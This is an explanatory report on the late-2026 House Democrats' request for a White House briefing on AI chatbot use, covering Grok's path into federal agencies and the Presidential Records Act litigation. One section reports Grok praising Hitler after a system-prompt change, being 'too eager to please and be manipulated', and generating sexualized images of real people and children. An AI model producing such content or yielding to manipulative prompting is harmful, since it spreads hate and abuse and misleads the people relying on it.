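# The House Democrats' request for a briefing on White House AI vendors and data security, October to December 2026

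## The request, the people behind it and the law it invokes

On October 28, 2026, two senior US House Democrats, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump about his use of AI chatbots. They told him that the law requires him to keep the questions he and his aides ask chatbots on official business, and the answers. They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11 about Trump's use of AI, the White House's record keeping, its contracts with AI companies, its security safeguards and outside companies' access to White House queries. TIME had reported on October 1 that Trump spent hours in the Oval Office questioning Grok, the chatbot of xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX.

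The letter is dated Wednesday, October 28. The lawmakers announced it on Thursday, October 29, in House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump's AI Chatbot Conversations* (2026), though Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, says it was unveiled on October 30. An AFP story, The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), credits Politico with obtaining the letter first. The briefing was due two weeks after the letter, and the midterm elections fell in between, on November 3.

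Nobody has published the exchanges with Grok. The public account comes from an unnamed official who, Cortellessa reports, was in the room in December 2025. Raskin and Garcia also relied on press reports of the meeting. In the text that House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they begin by asking Trump whether he has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok. One question reportedly put to Grok was how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured him a few weeks later, but according to The Korea Times, no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

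### The two lawmakers

Raskin is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia holds the same position on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans held the House in October 2026, so Jim Jordan chaired Judiciary and James Comer chaired Oversight. A ranking member cannot issue a subpoena alone, so Trump could decline the request without defying a legal order.

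The subject falls within the work of both committees. Judiciary oversees the Justice Department, whose lawyers had spent 2026 arguing that the law on presidential records is invalid. Oversight examines how the executive branch runs, and it has a role under the records law because a President who claims privilege over a record that the National Archives is about to release must tell the committee the same day.

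The two men had also worked together before. In October 2025 Raskin and Garcia (2025) wrote to Trump for documents about his claims against the Justice Department over past criminal investigations of him. The claims were worth about $230 million, according to CBS News' *2 top House Democrats ask for records on Trump's request*. In August 2026, before the Grok story broke, the two helped lead members of Congress in filing a court brief defending the Presidential Records Act (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026).

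Raskin and Garcia's letter includes a preservation request, a written notice asking someone to keep documents that an inquiry may later seek. Such a notice has little force of its own when it comes from two members of the minority. But they say they are only reminding Trump of a duty he already has, and whether they are right depends on the statute.

### Chatbots, prompts and outputs

Raskin and Garcia want both chatbot prompts (the text or files a user submits) and outputs (what the chatbot returns) to be kept. They name Grok, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and add that the list is not complete.

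The well-known chatbots normally run in the cloud, meaning on servers that the chatbot company owns or rents. A user's phone or laptop sends each question over the internet to those servers, which run the model and send back its answer. An official who types their thoughts into a cloud chatbot, instead of writing a memo by hand, therefore sends them to the company, which may keep a copy for some time, depending on its contract and settings. This is why a letter about record keeping also asks about vendors, the companies that supply an AI system or run it for the government.

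### The Presidential Records Act

For most of American history a President's papers were his own property. Franklin Roosevelt announced in 1938 that he would put his in a library open to the public, and in 1939 Congress allowed the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, to accept them as a gift. Later Presidents made similar gifts. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Presidential Records Act* (2026) explains that the law gave nobody a way to check whether a gift was complete. When Lyndon Johnson declared in 1971 that his library left out no mistake and nothing ugly or unpleasant, the public could not verify the claim.

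Richard Nixon ended the trust on which this rested. He resigned in August 1974 over Watergate, the scandal over a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's attempts to cover it up. His White House tape recordings were central evidence. In September he signed an agreement with Arthur Sampson, the head of the government's property agency, that allowed the tapes to be destroyed after ten years or at his death, whichever came first. In response, Congress passed a law ordering the agency to take possession of all Nixon's presidential materials. Gerald Ford signed it that December, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977.

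That law dealt with one President. Congress passed the *Presidential Records Act of 1978* for his successors, and it became law on November 4 of that year. It applies to records from January 20, 1981 onward, the day Ronald Reagan took office. Its central rule, in section 2202 of title 44 of the US Code, is that the United States keeps "complete ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. A President has custody of them while in office but does not own them.

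What counts as a presidential record is the harder part. The definition in section 2201, which the National Archives' *Presidential Records (44 U.S.C. Chapter 22)* reproduces, has four elements, and an item must satisfy all of them:

1. It is documentary material. The statute lists books, letters, memoranda, photographs, maps and much else, and takes in recordings "in analog, digital, or any other form".
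2. Someone covered by the Act created it or received it. A letter from a foreign leader qualifies although nobody in the White House wrote a word of it.
3. That someone is the President, the President's immediate staff, or a unit or person in the Executive Office of the President whose function is to advise or assist him. The Executive Office is the White House staff together with the offices around it.
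4. The creation or receipt happened in the course of activities that relate to the President's constitutional, statutory, official or ceremonial duties, or that have an effect on carrying them out.

The fourth element is broad. A document does not have to record a decision or lead to one, as long as the activity related to the job. The Congressional Research Service notes that since amendments in 2014, the test has also depended on the content of the information, not the medium that holds it. Raskin and Garcia rely on these features when they argue that prompts and outputs are presidential records, an argument examined in a later section.

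The Act does not cover personal records, which are materials of a purely private or nonpublic character that neither relate to nor affect the President's duties. A diary is the standard example, provided nobody prepares, uses or circulates it in the course of government business. Papers that concern only the President's own election are also personal. The definition includes any reasonably separable part of a document, so if a page of notes covers a grandchild's birthday and a military operation, the birthday notes could be personal and the military notes public property.

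The President and his staff must, as far as practicable, categorize each item as a presidential or personal record when they create or receive it, and file the two kinds separately. The Congressional Research Service describes the President's discretion over this sorting as high. The Archivist advises the White House on request but has no direct authority over its records program.

The Archivist has little control over presidential records during a presidency and much more afterwards. A sitting President is solely responsible for custody of the records and access to them. The Archivist may store material for him but may not disclose it without his direction. Before disposing of a record, the President must get the Archivist's views in writing. If the Archivist objects, the President must give committees of Congress at least 60 days' notice, counted in days of continuous session. A President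 or aide who sends a presidential record from an unofficial messaging account must copy an official account or forward the message to one within 20 days.

When the President leaves office, legal custody of the records passes immediately to the Archivist. According to the National Archives' *Presidential Records Act (PRA) of 1978*, the public can begin to request records five years later, but the departing President can restrict six categories, including classified material and confidential advice from aides, for up to twelve years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so public requests can begin in 2034 and the restrictions can last until 2041.

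Congress can get a former President's records before the public can, but the Act gives it no automatic access to the records of a sitting President, who may also claim executive privilege. That helps explain why, in their announcement, Raskin and Garcia asked for records to be preserved and for a briefing, but did not demand that Trump hand over the transcripts.

The Act's enforcement is weak. Willfully and unlawfully destroying government records is a crime that carries up to three years in prison, but the Archivist cannot investigate a loss independently and has to go through the Attorney General, who serves under the President. The head of an agency is responsible for reporting a loss of its records, and the Congressional Research Service observes that in the White House that person would be the President. Since April 2026, the Justice Department has maintained that the whole Act is unconstitutional,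 a claim now before an appeals court.

### Presidential records and federal records

The rest of the executive branch follows a different law, the Federal Records Act, which Congress passed in 1950 on the advice of a commission on government organization led by former President Herbert Hoover. Congress wanted agencies to create and keep proper records of their work. The National Archives directly oversees record keeping at agencies but cannot do so at the White House. Agencies may treat many records as temporary and discard them on a schedule, whereas every presidential record starts out as permanent. The public can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act without waiting for a presidency to end.

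The two laws cover different parts of the Executive Office of the President. The National Archives classifies the records of the White House Office, the Office of the Vice President, the National Security Council and the National Economic Council as presidential, and those of the Office of Management and Budget, the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as federal. Two officials in the Executive Office could therefore put the same question to the same chatbot and have recordkeeping duties under different laws.

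This distinction matters because Raskin and Garcia's letter also raises events outside the White House. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, recounts two of their examples: the American attack that hit a primary school in Iran, and an occasion when US forces nearly stopped a ship at sea because of a mistaken identification. Both concern the armed forces, whose files are federal records. Even if the White House kept all its own chatbot exchanges, they would reveal little about either episode unless the President or his advisers had sent or received something about it.

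### Main dates, 2025 to 2026

- April 2025: Nearly 50 House Democrats object to unauthorized AI in the administration. The Star's *Nearly 50 House Democrats say no to unauthorized AI in Trump administration* (2025) cites Reuters reporting that DOGE, the cost-cutting team Trump entrusted to Musk, uses Grok heavily.
- December 2025: Trump and Musk meet in the Oval Office, where, by the later account of an official present, Trump questions Grok for hours. US forces capture Maduro a few weeks afterwards.
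- February 9, 2026: In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, senators raise concerns about his announcement that Grok will operate inside the Defense Department's network.
- April 1, 2026: The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the executive branch, concludes that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional.
- April 7, 2026: American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, announces a lawsuit with historians to defend the Act.
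- May 20, 2026: A federal district court in Washington orders the administration to comply with the Act while the case continues.
- September 18, 2026: CNN reports on the misidentified ship, and Bloomberg on the part that reliance on AI played in the school strike.
- October 1, 2026: TIME publishes its account of the Oval Office meeting.
- October 16, 2026: Appeals judges press the administration's lawyer for some limit on a President's power over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.
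- October 28, 2026: Raskin and Garcia write to Trump. They release the letter the next day.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House, with control to pass in January 2027. CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* later describes Garcia as the expected chairman of Oversight.
- November 11, 2026: The deadline for the briefing.
- Early December 2026: There is still no public report of a briefing, or of a ruling from the appeals court.

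## How Grok and other chatbots entered the federal government, 2025 to 2026

Federal staff were reportedly using Grok months before any agency announced a contract for it. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported that a member of DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting team, had built an "AI assistant" for colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model. The staffer, who also worked for Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, hosted the assistant on a subdomain of an outside website. DOGE reportedly also used GSAi, a chatbot that ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. House Democrats repeated these details in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Don Beyer (2025), but they relied on press reports and produced no contract or usage log. The Reuters account of heavy Grok use at DOGE is also press reporting.

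The letter, dated April 16, went to Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for how agencies buy and use AI. Forty-eight Democrats signed it, according to Nextgov's *House Dems demand DOGE ‘immediately terminate’ unauthorized AI use*. They told Vought to shut down any AI system that lacked approval from FedRAMP, the government program that assesses the security of cloud services, or from an equivalent process. They also asked whether the administration had used xAI's models, who could see what staff typed into them, and how the government would stop AI companies from training on it. They were particularly concerned about Musk's position because federal data could give xAI an advantage that no competitor could buy. They wanted answers by April 25. xAI had a federal contract within three months.

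Some of the same Democrats had already tried a more formal route, a resolution of inquiry, which the House uses to ask the President for documents. Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico introduced *H. Res. 286* (2025) on April 1, with Garcia among its 20 cosponsors. It sought documents on any AI that Musk or DOGE had brought into an agency, the federal data that went into it, and any steps to deal with Musk's conflicts of interest. The President would have had 14 days to respond if the House adopted the resolution. It went to the Oversight Committee, where Republicans had the majority, and there is no known vote to adopt it.

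### The Pentagon award and the antisemitic posts of July 2025

In early July 2025 Grok, which also answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, cast doubt on the Holocaust and called itself "MechaHitler". One explanation is that someone had apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user types anything, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The line later disappeared, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. Musk instead blamed the users, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes him as saying that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Neither explanation is reassuring to a government buyer, because the first means that a small edit by the company can change the answers a great many people get, and the second means that anyone can get the answer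 they want by phrasing a question the right way.

The Defense Department went ahead within days. On July 14 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The ceiling is the most the department may spend under each contract, so it does not show what xAI has earned. The department wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a multi-step task instead of only answering a question. The same day, xAI launched a division for government customers. It also announced that it had joined the General Services Administration schedule, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

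The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the government's central buying. Its schedule is a catalog of commercial products at prices GSA has already negotiated, and agencies can order from it without running a full competition of their own. By GSA's count, sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. A listing is therefore valuable to a software company, though it does not require any agency to buy.

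Lawmakers reacted to the posts and the contract together. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer condemned the Pentagon award on the Senate floor, and a group of Jewish Democrats wrote to Hegseth. Senators James Lankford, Republican of Oklahoma, and Jacky Rosen, Democrat of Nevada, led a letter to Musk that Representative Chris Smith, Republican of New Jersey, also signed. The signers asked what xAI did to prevent hate speech and whether it had seen warning signs before releasing its updates. xAI did not immediately comment to Axios, but according to a post from Grok's account, the company had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

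Garcia, who had just become ranking member of the Oversight Committee, sent his own letter to GSA that month with his predecessor, Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts. FedScoop had found signs in public code that GSA's programmers were preparing to add Grok to GSAi, and the code then disappeared from public view. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government* lists their requests: GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, the full history of the deleted code, and the names and financial disclosures of everyone at GSA who was evaluating xAI's models. They alleged that agencies might be able to adopt Grok without the legally required privacy and security procedures. The issue was less clear-cut than they made it sound, because not every AI tool has to go through FedRAMP, as FedScoop pointed out. GSA put Grok on sale the following month.

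### The 42-cent deal

GSA and xAI had met on June 4, and according to Wired they were close to an agreement when the antisemitic posts derailed it. In August GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but not Grok. Late that month Josh Gruenbaum, head of GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, emailed his staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". Wired published the emails, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* recounts them. Within days Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on GSA's online marketplace through the reseller Carahsoft.

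The email is the best public evidence that the White House took a direct interest in Grok as a product. But it is one official's account of what the White House wanted, and no instruction from the White House itself has become public. No one outside the government seems to know why the instruction came when it did. Trump and Musk had quarreled in public over the President's spending bill earlier that year, before Grok's July posts.

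An unnamed GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's AI safety team had meanwhile tried to reproduce the July failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, checked both models for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The office of GSA's chief data officer then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The official said monitoring would continue.

Under the agreement of September 25, 2025, any federal agency could buy Grok 4 and the cheaper Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). The price covers unlimited seats per agency, with a minimum subscription of 18 months, according to a purchase sheet from Carahsoft. xAI also promised training and a team of engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their work.

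Grok was a latecomer to a set of similar bargains, which GSA groups under the name OneGov.

| Company and product | First OneGov price | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | $1 per agency per year | New deal from October 2026 to December 31, 2028, with usage at half price |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 per agency per year | Due to end on September 30, 2026, with no renewal announced by September 10 |
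| Google, Gemini | Under $1 | Due to end on September 30, 2026, with no renewal announced by September 10 |
| xAI, Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Runs to March 2027 |

The government justified these deals largely by access and cost. Gruenbaum called wide access to advanced models essential to an efficient and accountable government, and GSA presented OneGov as a way to get such models cheaply into every agency. Musk said that xAI had the most capable models in the world. GSA also said it was considering all AI companies equally, and by that reasoning, leaving Grok out would have been a kind of favoritism. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that by September 2026 the agency was crediting OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools.

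A price of 42 cents for an entire department is plainly introductory. OpenAI's new contract gives some idea of later pricing, with agencies paying for what they use at a discount and no access fee or minimum spend. By the time of that contract, according to OpenAI, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT.

### The civic groups' three letters

The most persistent objectors were outside Congress. In August 2025 a coalition of more than 30 advocacy groups asked Vought to bar Grok from government. They argued that Grok, given its record, did not meet the standard in Trump's July order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) also traces this argument to the administration's AI Action Plan. Besides the Hitler posts, Grok had brought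 up a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations earlier that year.

GSA signed its agreement with xAI a few weeks later. The groups, led by Public Citizen, wrote again at the end of October. According to FedScoop's *The fight over Grok in government rages on*, they said Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had confirmed that Grok's behavior was exactly what the order was meant to prevent. They sent a third letter in February 2026, urging OMB to suspend Grok and remove it from agencies.

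The groups' argument is strong on its own terms, since they asked the administration only to apply its own rule. But GSA could answer that it had run the tests and that Grok 4 had passed. The July posts also came from the public version of Grok on X, and an agency's version may run with different instructions. The groups' evidence did not show how often the government product fails, if it does. OMB did not stop the purchases, and Grok spread to more agencies.

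### Sexualized images and the Pentagon network

In January 2026, before the third letter, Grok produced sexualized images of women and children on X, including fake pornographic pictures of real people. Several investigations followed. That month, Hegseth announced in a speech at SpaceX that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Defense Department's network.

Six Democratic senators, including Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, wrote to Hegseth on February 9 (Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff, 2026). They asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's earlier failures before the announcement, whether it had compared Grok with rival chatbots, and how it would protect service members' data. They also asked whether X or any other outside party would have access to the department's prompts, outputs and logs. They asked separately about SpaceX's access because SpaceX was already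 a defense contractor and had just acquired xAI. They set a deadline of March 2. Eight months later, Raskin and Garcia asked the White House much the same questions about outside access.

### Which agencies use Grok

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and these lists are the best guide to where Grok has gone. FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure* describes the picture in early 2026:

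- The Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the government, listed Grok as in production, with first use in the first quarter of 2026. It rated the use "low-impact", a category that the administration's own AI rules do not define.
- The Treasury Department said that its software engineers were testing Grok.
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, was piloting it for general research and for writing and summarizing documents.
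- The Department of Health and Human Services listed "xAI gov" for scheduling social media posts and for first drafts of documents and briefings.

The uses listed in the inventories are all fairly routine. But the inventories leave out the Defense Department, anything related to national security and most research and development, so the most sensitive uses would not appear.

Politics had some effect on which chatbots agencies used. Anthropic and the Defense Department had fallen out over the limits the company places on its technology, and Trump had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products shortly before the Office of Personnel Management updated its list. The office dropped Claude, though its spokeswoman said that Grok's addition was already under way and was unrelated. The link was more direct at Treasury, where engineers were trying Grok, along with Google's and OpenAI's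 tools, in place of Anthropic's Claude Code. The ban did not last in that form. By June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described a White House "slapped down" over the ban and agencies asking for Anthropic's newest model. The Pentagon still designated the company a supply chain risk in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

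Grok remained a minor tool at civilian agencies. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop in April that among the government technologists she talks to, "ChatGPT and Claude are way more prominent". In late October Wilkinson found that Grok's use was still growing. Treasury, Health and Human Services and the Office of Personnel Management all used it to some degree, but it was struggling to attract users elsewhere.

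### The FedRAMP High application

xAI lacked FedRAMP High authorization, the government's strictest security approval for cloud services, which covers the most sensitive unclassified work. It emerged in April 2026 that the company was seeking this authorization for Grok Enterprise for Government, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* explains that xAI must meet more than 400 security controls, pass a third-party assessment and have its documentation reviewed. The accounting firm Schellman estimates that the process can take a couple of years.

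The application was still pending on October 29, 2026, the day Raskin and Garcia released their letter, according to Wilkinson. Agencies had been using Grok for months without that approval, relying on their own checks and xAI's assurances. This did not in itself break any rule. ChatGPT Enterprise had received authorization in April 2026, though at the lower FedRAMP Moderate level, according to OpenAI (2026).

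Even a High authorization would address only some of the objections, because FedRAMP assesses data security and does little to check whether a chatbot's answers are accurate or slanted. Wirtschafter expected approval for Grok to undermine public trust in the government's use of AI, because she thinks the model has a clear political agenda.

### What is public about the White House's own tools

All of these contracts and listings concern agencies. No contract or license is publicly known for chatbots used by the President, his aides or the rest of the Executive Office of the President, though one may well exist. When xAI launched its government service, it said that any federal "department, agency, or office" could buy its products, wording that appears to include the White House.

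The closest public link between the White House and Grok is America.gov, a website that Trump launched on September 29, 2026. Its chatbot uses about 29,000 official websites to answer questions about government services, such as how to replace a Social Security card. The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and GSA operates it. The site does not prominently identify its models, but *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said they are Grok and Gemini. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Google blog post confirmed the company's involvement.

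A White House team has built a product on Grok, and the government presumably has an agreement with xAI that covers it. Members of the public use it on America.gov to ask about passports and Medicare. An agreement for that website would not necessarily cover a national security aide, or the President in the Oval Office, asking Grok about Venezuela.

White House staff might be using chatbots under a government license, through ordinary consumer accounts or on someone else's device. The chatbot company's obligations could be quite different in each case, and outsiders cannot tell which terms apply without seeing the contracts. Raskin and Garcia requested a briefing on vendor contracts to find out.

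## The 2026 dispute over presidential records and where chatbot exchanges fit

Raskin and Garcia told Trump that the Presidential Records Act requires him to keep his exchanges with chatbots. His administration has maintained since April 1, 2026, that the Act is void. A federal judge rejected that view in May, and an appeals court was still considering it when the two lawmakers wrote. If the administration wins, the Act will not require the White House to keep any records, including chatbot conversations. If it loses, someone will still have to decide how the 1978 law applies to chatbots, and courts have limited power to make a President follow it.

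### The opinion, the memorandum and the lawsuits

After his first term, Trump and the National Archives fought over papers he had taken to Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling classified documents. A judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*.

In 2026 White House Counsel David Warrington asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, replied on April 1 that it was not. He argued in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that Congress had no power to pass the Act and that it strengthens Congress at the expense of an independent presidency. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional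 Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, but they do not bind courts.

Warrington sent new instructions to White House staff the next day. Staff were to preserve material related to their duties in any medium, use official email for work, and leave all records behind when they left their jobs. They could not permanently delete emails or anything saved to an official laptop or network. Staff had to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained information not available elsewhere.

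The White House presented this as routine. Its spokeswoman, Abigail Jackson, promised "a rigorous records retention program", and Justice Department lawyers later argued that the policy was "consistent" with the Act, as CNN (2026) reported.

The American Historical Association and American Oversight sued on April 6 in *American Historical Association v. Trump*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and another watchdog, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), filed a second suit on April 24. On April 29 fourteen Senate Democrats wrote to Warrington, asking him to confirm by May 8 that the White House would keep following the Act. On May 4 Democratic senators Gary Peters and Richard Durbin wrote to Gaiser, asking him to withdraw his opinion. They argued that he had focused on a minor provision about Congress's access to records, which a court could strike down while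 leaving the rest of the Act in force.

Judge John D. Bates heard both lawsuits together on May 13 and ruled a week later. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he found that the Act is probably constitutional and that Warrington's instructions probably fall short of it. He said "likely" because the challengers had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. He saw a substantial risk that the White House would lose records in three ways:

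- **Text messages.** Staff could copy the important part of a text into a memo and then delete the text. Warrington also told them to avoid personal devices "whenever possible", which accepts that they will sometimes use them, but he made no arrangement for saving what was on them.
- **The President's own records.** Warrington wrote only to staff, so his instructions did not cover anything that Trump or Vice President JD Vance created.
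- **Disposal.** The government's lawyer could not tell Bates that Trump would consult the Archivist before destroying a record, as the Act requires.

A chatbot conversation could be lost in any of these ways.

Bates ordered the White House to comply with the Act and to stop relying on the April opinion and memorandum. The order took effect on May 26 and covers chief of staff Susie Wiles, her deputy Stephen Miller, the National Security Council and employees across the Executive Office of the President, CBS News reported. It does not cover Trump or Vance. Bates also left out the National Archives and the Justice Department because the challengers had not shown that either was harming them.

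The administration appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Nos. 26-5185 and 26-5186). Three judges heard the argument on October 16. News coverage had reported no decision by early December, so White House staff were apparently still under Bates's order to follow the Act when Raskin and Garcia wrote on October 28.

### Whether Congress can claim a President's papers

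Much of Gaiser's opinion is history. In 1792 a House committee asked George Washington for papers about a military campaign, and his Cabinet agreed that a President could hand over what the public good allowed and refuse the rest. Washington later refused to give the House papers on the Jay Treaty with Britain, and many Presidents followed his example. Presidents took their files home when they left office, and Congress sometimes paid large sums for them. The D.C. Circuit found in 1992 that Presidents before 1974 had complete control over their papers.

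Gaiser then considered and rejected each power that might support the Act. Congress may investigate, but only for a legislative purpose, and he thought that keeping papers for posterity was not enough. It may regulate agencies because it created them, but it did not create the presidency. It may attach conditions to federal money, but that is different from giving orders to another branch. It may also help the President carry out his powers, but Gaiser read the Act as restricting the President.

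The history is strong evidence of who owned the papers before Congress acted, but weaker evidence that Congress could never change the rule. Many of the examples also concern lawmakers demanding documents from a sitting President, which the Act gives Congress no automatic right to obtain.

Bates relied mainly on the Constitution's Property Clause, a power that Gaiser had left off his list. The clause lets Congress make rules for "Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". The Supreme Court has applied it to electricity generated on federal land and to wild animals living there, so Bates saw no reason to limit it to real estate. He reasoned that the government already owns what its officials produce at work, and that Congress may spell out that ownership for future Presidents.

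The administration replied that Congress cannot turn private property into public property by passing a law. Bates answered that the Act takes nothing from anyone, because it applied only to Presidents who took office after it passed, and they never owned their official papers. For the same reason, the 1992 case does not settle the matter. The court held that Richard Nixon was entitled to compensation for his papers, but it treated the later Act as a separate question.

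Bates found a second basis in Congress's power to pass laws that help the rest of the government work honestly and efficiently. Current lawmakers developed this point in the *Brief of 106 Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2026), the filing that Raskin and Garcia helped lead. A commission that Congress set up after Watergate reported in 1977 that the government needed systematic records to keep running, to let people judge its conduct and to preserve the nation's history. Congress drew heavily on the report and agreed on the Act's final wording with the White House and the Justice Department. This history makes it hard to argue that the Act has no legitimate purpose.

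The administration's best argument may be a comparison with the Supreme Court. If Congress owns whatever officials write at work, it could presumably claim the justices' papers too, which would alarm many supporters of the Records Act. Bates answered only "Perhaps", adding that judges' life tenure and other differences would require a separate analysis. Judge Justin Walker, whom Trump appointed, pressed the same point in October. Daniel Jacobson, for the challengers, said the presidency and the judiciary are different, according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report.

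### Whether the Act interferes with the President's work

The administration also says that the Act harms work inside the White House, because aides may hold back honest advice if they expect the public to read it one day, and because record keeping takes time they could spend helping the President.

Bates thought both burdens were small. The public cannot see the records until years after a President leaves, and the former President can still go to court then to claim privilege. The government gave no figures for the cost of complying. The Office of Legal Counsel itself told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised no substantial separation of powers problem, and every President since has followed the Act, including Trump in his first term. Peterson, Carlin and colleagues (2026) supported the challengers in the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae*. The group includes six former archivists,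 who know the work better than most but are hardly neutral about its value.

The administration also told Bates that the replacement policy it had voluntarily adopted was about as demanding as the Act, which makes it awkward to call the Act's requirements unbearable. The administration would mainly gain discretion from its position, since it could change its own policy at any time and could keep the papers after Trump leaves office.

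Both sides have to deal with the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, which upheld the law that put Nixon's tapes and papers under government control. The Court considered whether that law stopped the executive branch from doing its constitutional job and, if so, whether an overriding need justified the interference. It thought the intrusion was limited, partly because the materials stayed with officials in the executive branch. It also rejected the idea that advisers need absolute secrecy to speak freely.

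Gaiser answered that the 1974 law was narrower and responded to an emergency. As a fallback, he argued that the Court had decided the case wrongly. The challengers argued that the decision settles the matter. Bates called the decision highly informative but not controlling.

The differences between the two laws help each side a little. The 1978 Act covers every President, including those who have done nothing wrong, so Congress cannot justify it by citing a particular scandal. But it gives each President advance notice of the rules before he takes office, and control of his records during his term, neither of which Nixon had. The administration preferred a 2020 case, *Trump v. Mazars*, in which the Supreme Court told judges to look carefully at congressional subpoenas for a President's personal financial records. Bates found it less relevant because it concerned Congress's implied power to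 investigate, while the Records Act rests on powers written into the Constitution.

The appeals judges seemed doubtful of the administration's case. John Bailey, for the Justice Department, warned that a future President might use the records to embarrass a predecessor's staff. Judge Cornelia Pillard called that "such a sad and such a partisan view", Raw Story reported. Judge Patricia Millett asked how Presidents had got reliable advice for decades under the Act. The judges noted that a President who owned his papers could sell them or leave them to his heirs, and Pillard imagined a relative selling them to a foreign adversary. Bailey replied that a former President would look after them better than a hostile successor would.

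Walker also had concerns about the Act, including whether a foreign adversary could use AI to search the stored records. Barack Obama appointed the other two judges, so a two-to-one decision for the challengers seems quite possible, though questions at a hearing are an imperfect guide. Only the Supreme Court, not an appeals court, can overrule the 1977 decision, and *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the dispute could end up there.

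### When a chatbot conversation is a presidential record

No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers chatbot conversations. But if the Act is valid, its definition fits many of them fairly easily. It covers electronic material that the President or his staff create or receive in the course of official business, and a chatbot user creates the prompt and receives the output. It should not matter that a machine wrote the output, because the definition does not limit who or what produced the material received. The harder issues are who used the chatbot, for what purpose, and whether anything was saved.

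Suppose a White House speechwriter uses a chatbot under a government license to draft a toast for a state dinner. This is the easiest case to classify. The prompts and drafts meet the definition of presidential records because the writer is on the President's staff, the toast is part of the President's ceremonial duties, and the material exists as text. Rejected drafts also count, because the definition does not depend on whether anyone used the material. A speech that concerned only Trump's own election would be a personal record.

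The White House could object that it doesn't need to keep the chat because the finished toast is already in its files. It made a similar argument about text messages, saying that Congress could not have meant to require keeping informal exchanges with no unique information. Bates found no such exception in the Act for material that meets the definition, though he accepted that some texts are too trivial to matter. A prompt asking a chatbot to fix the commas might be equally trivial. But if the writer asked it to soften a line about China, the chat would show what the White House considered and dropped, which the finished toast would not.

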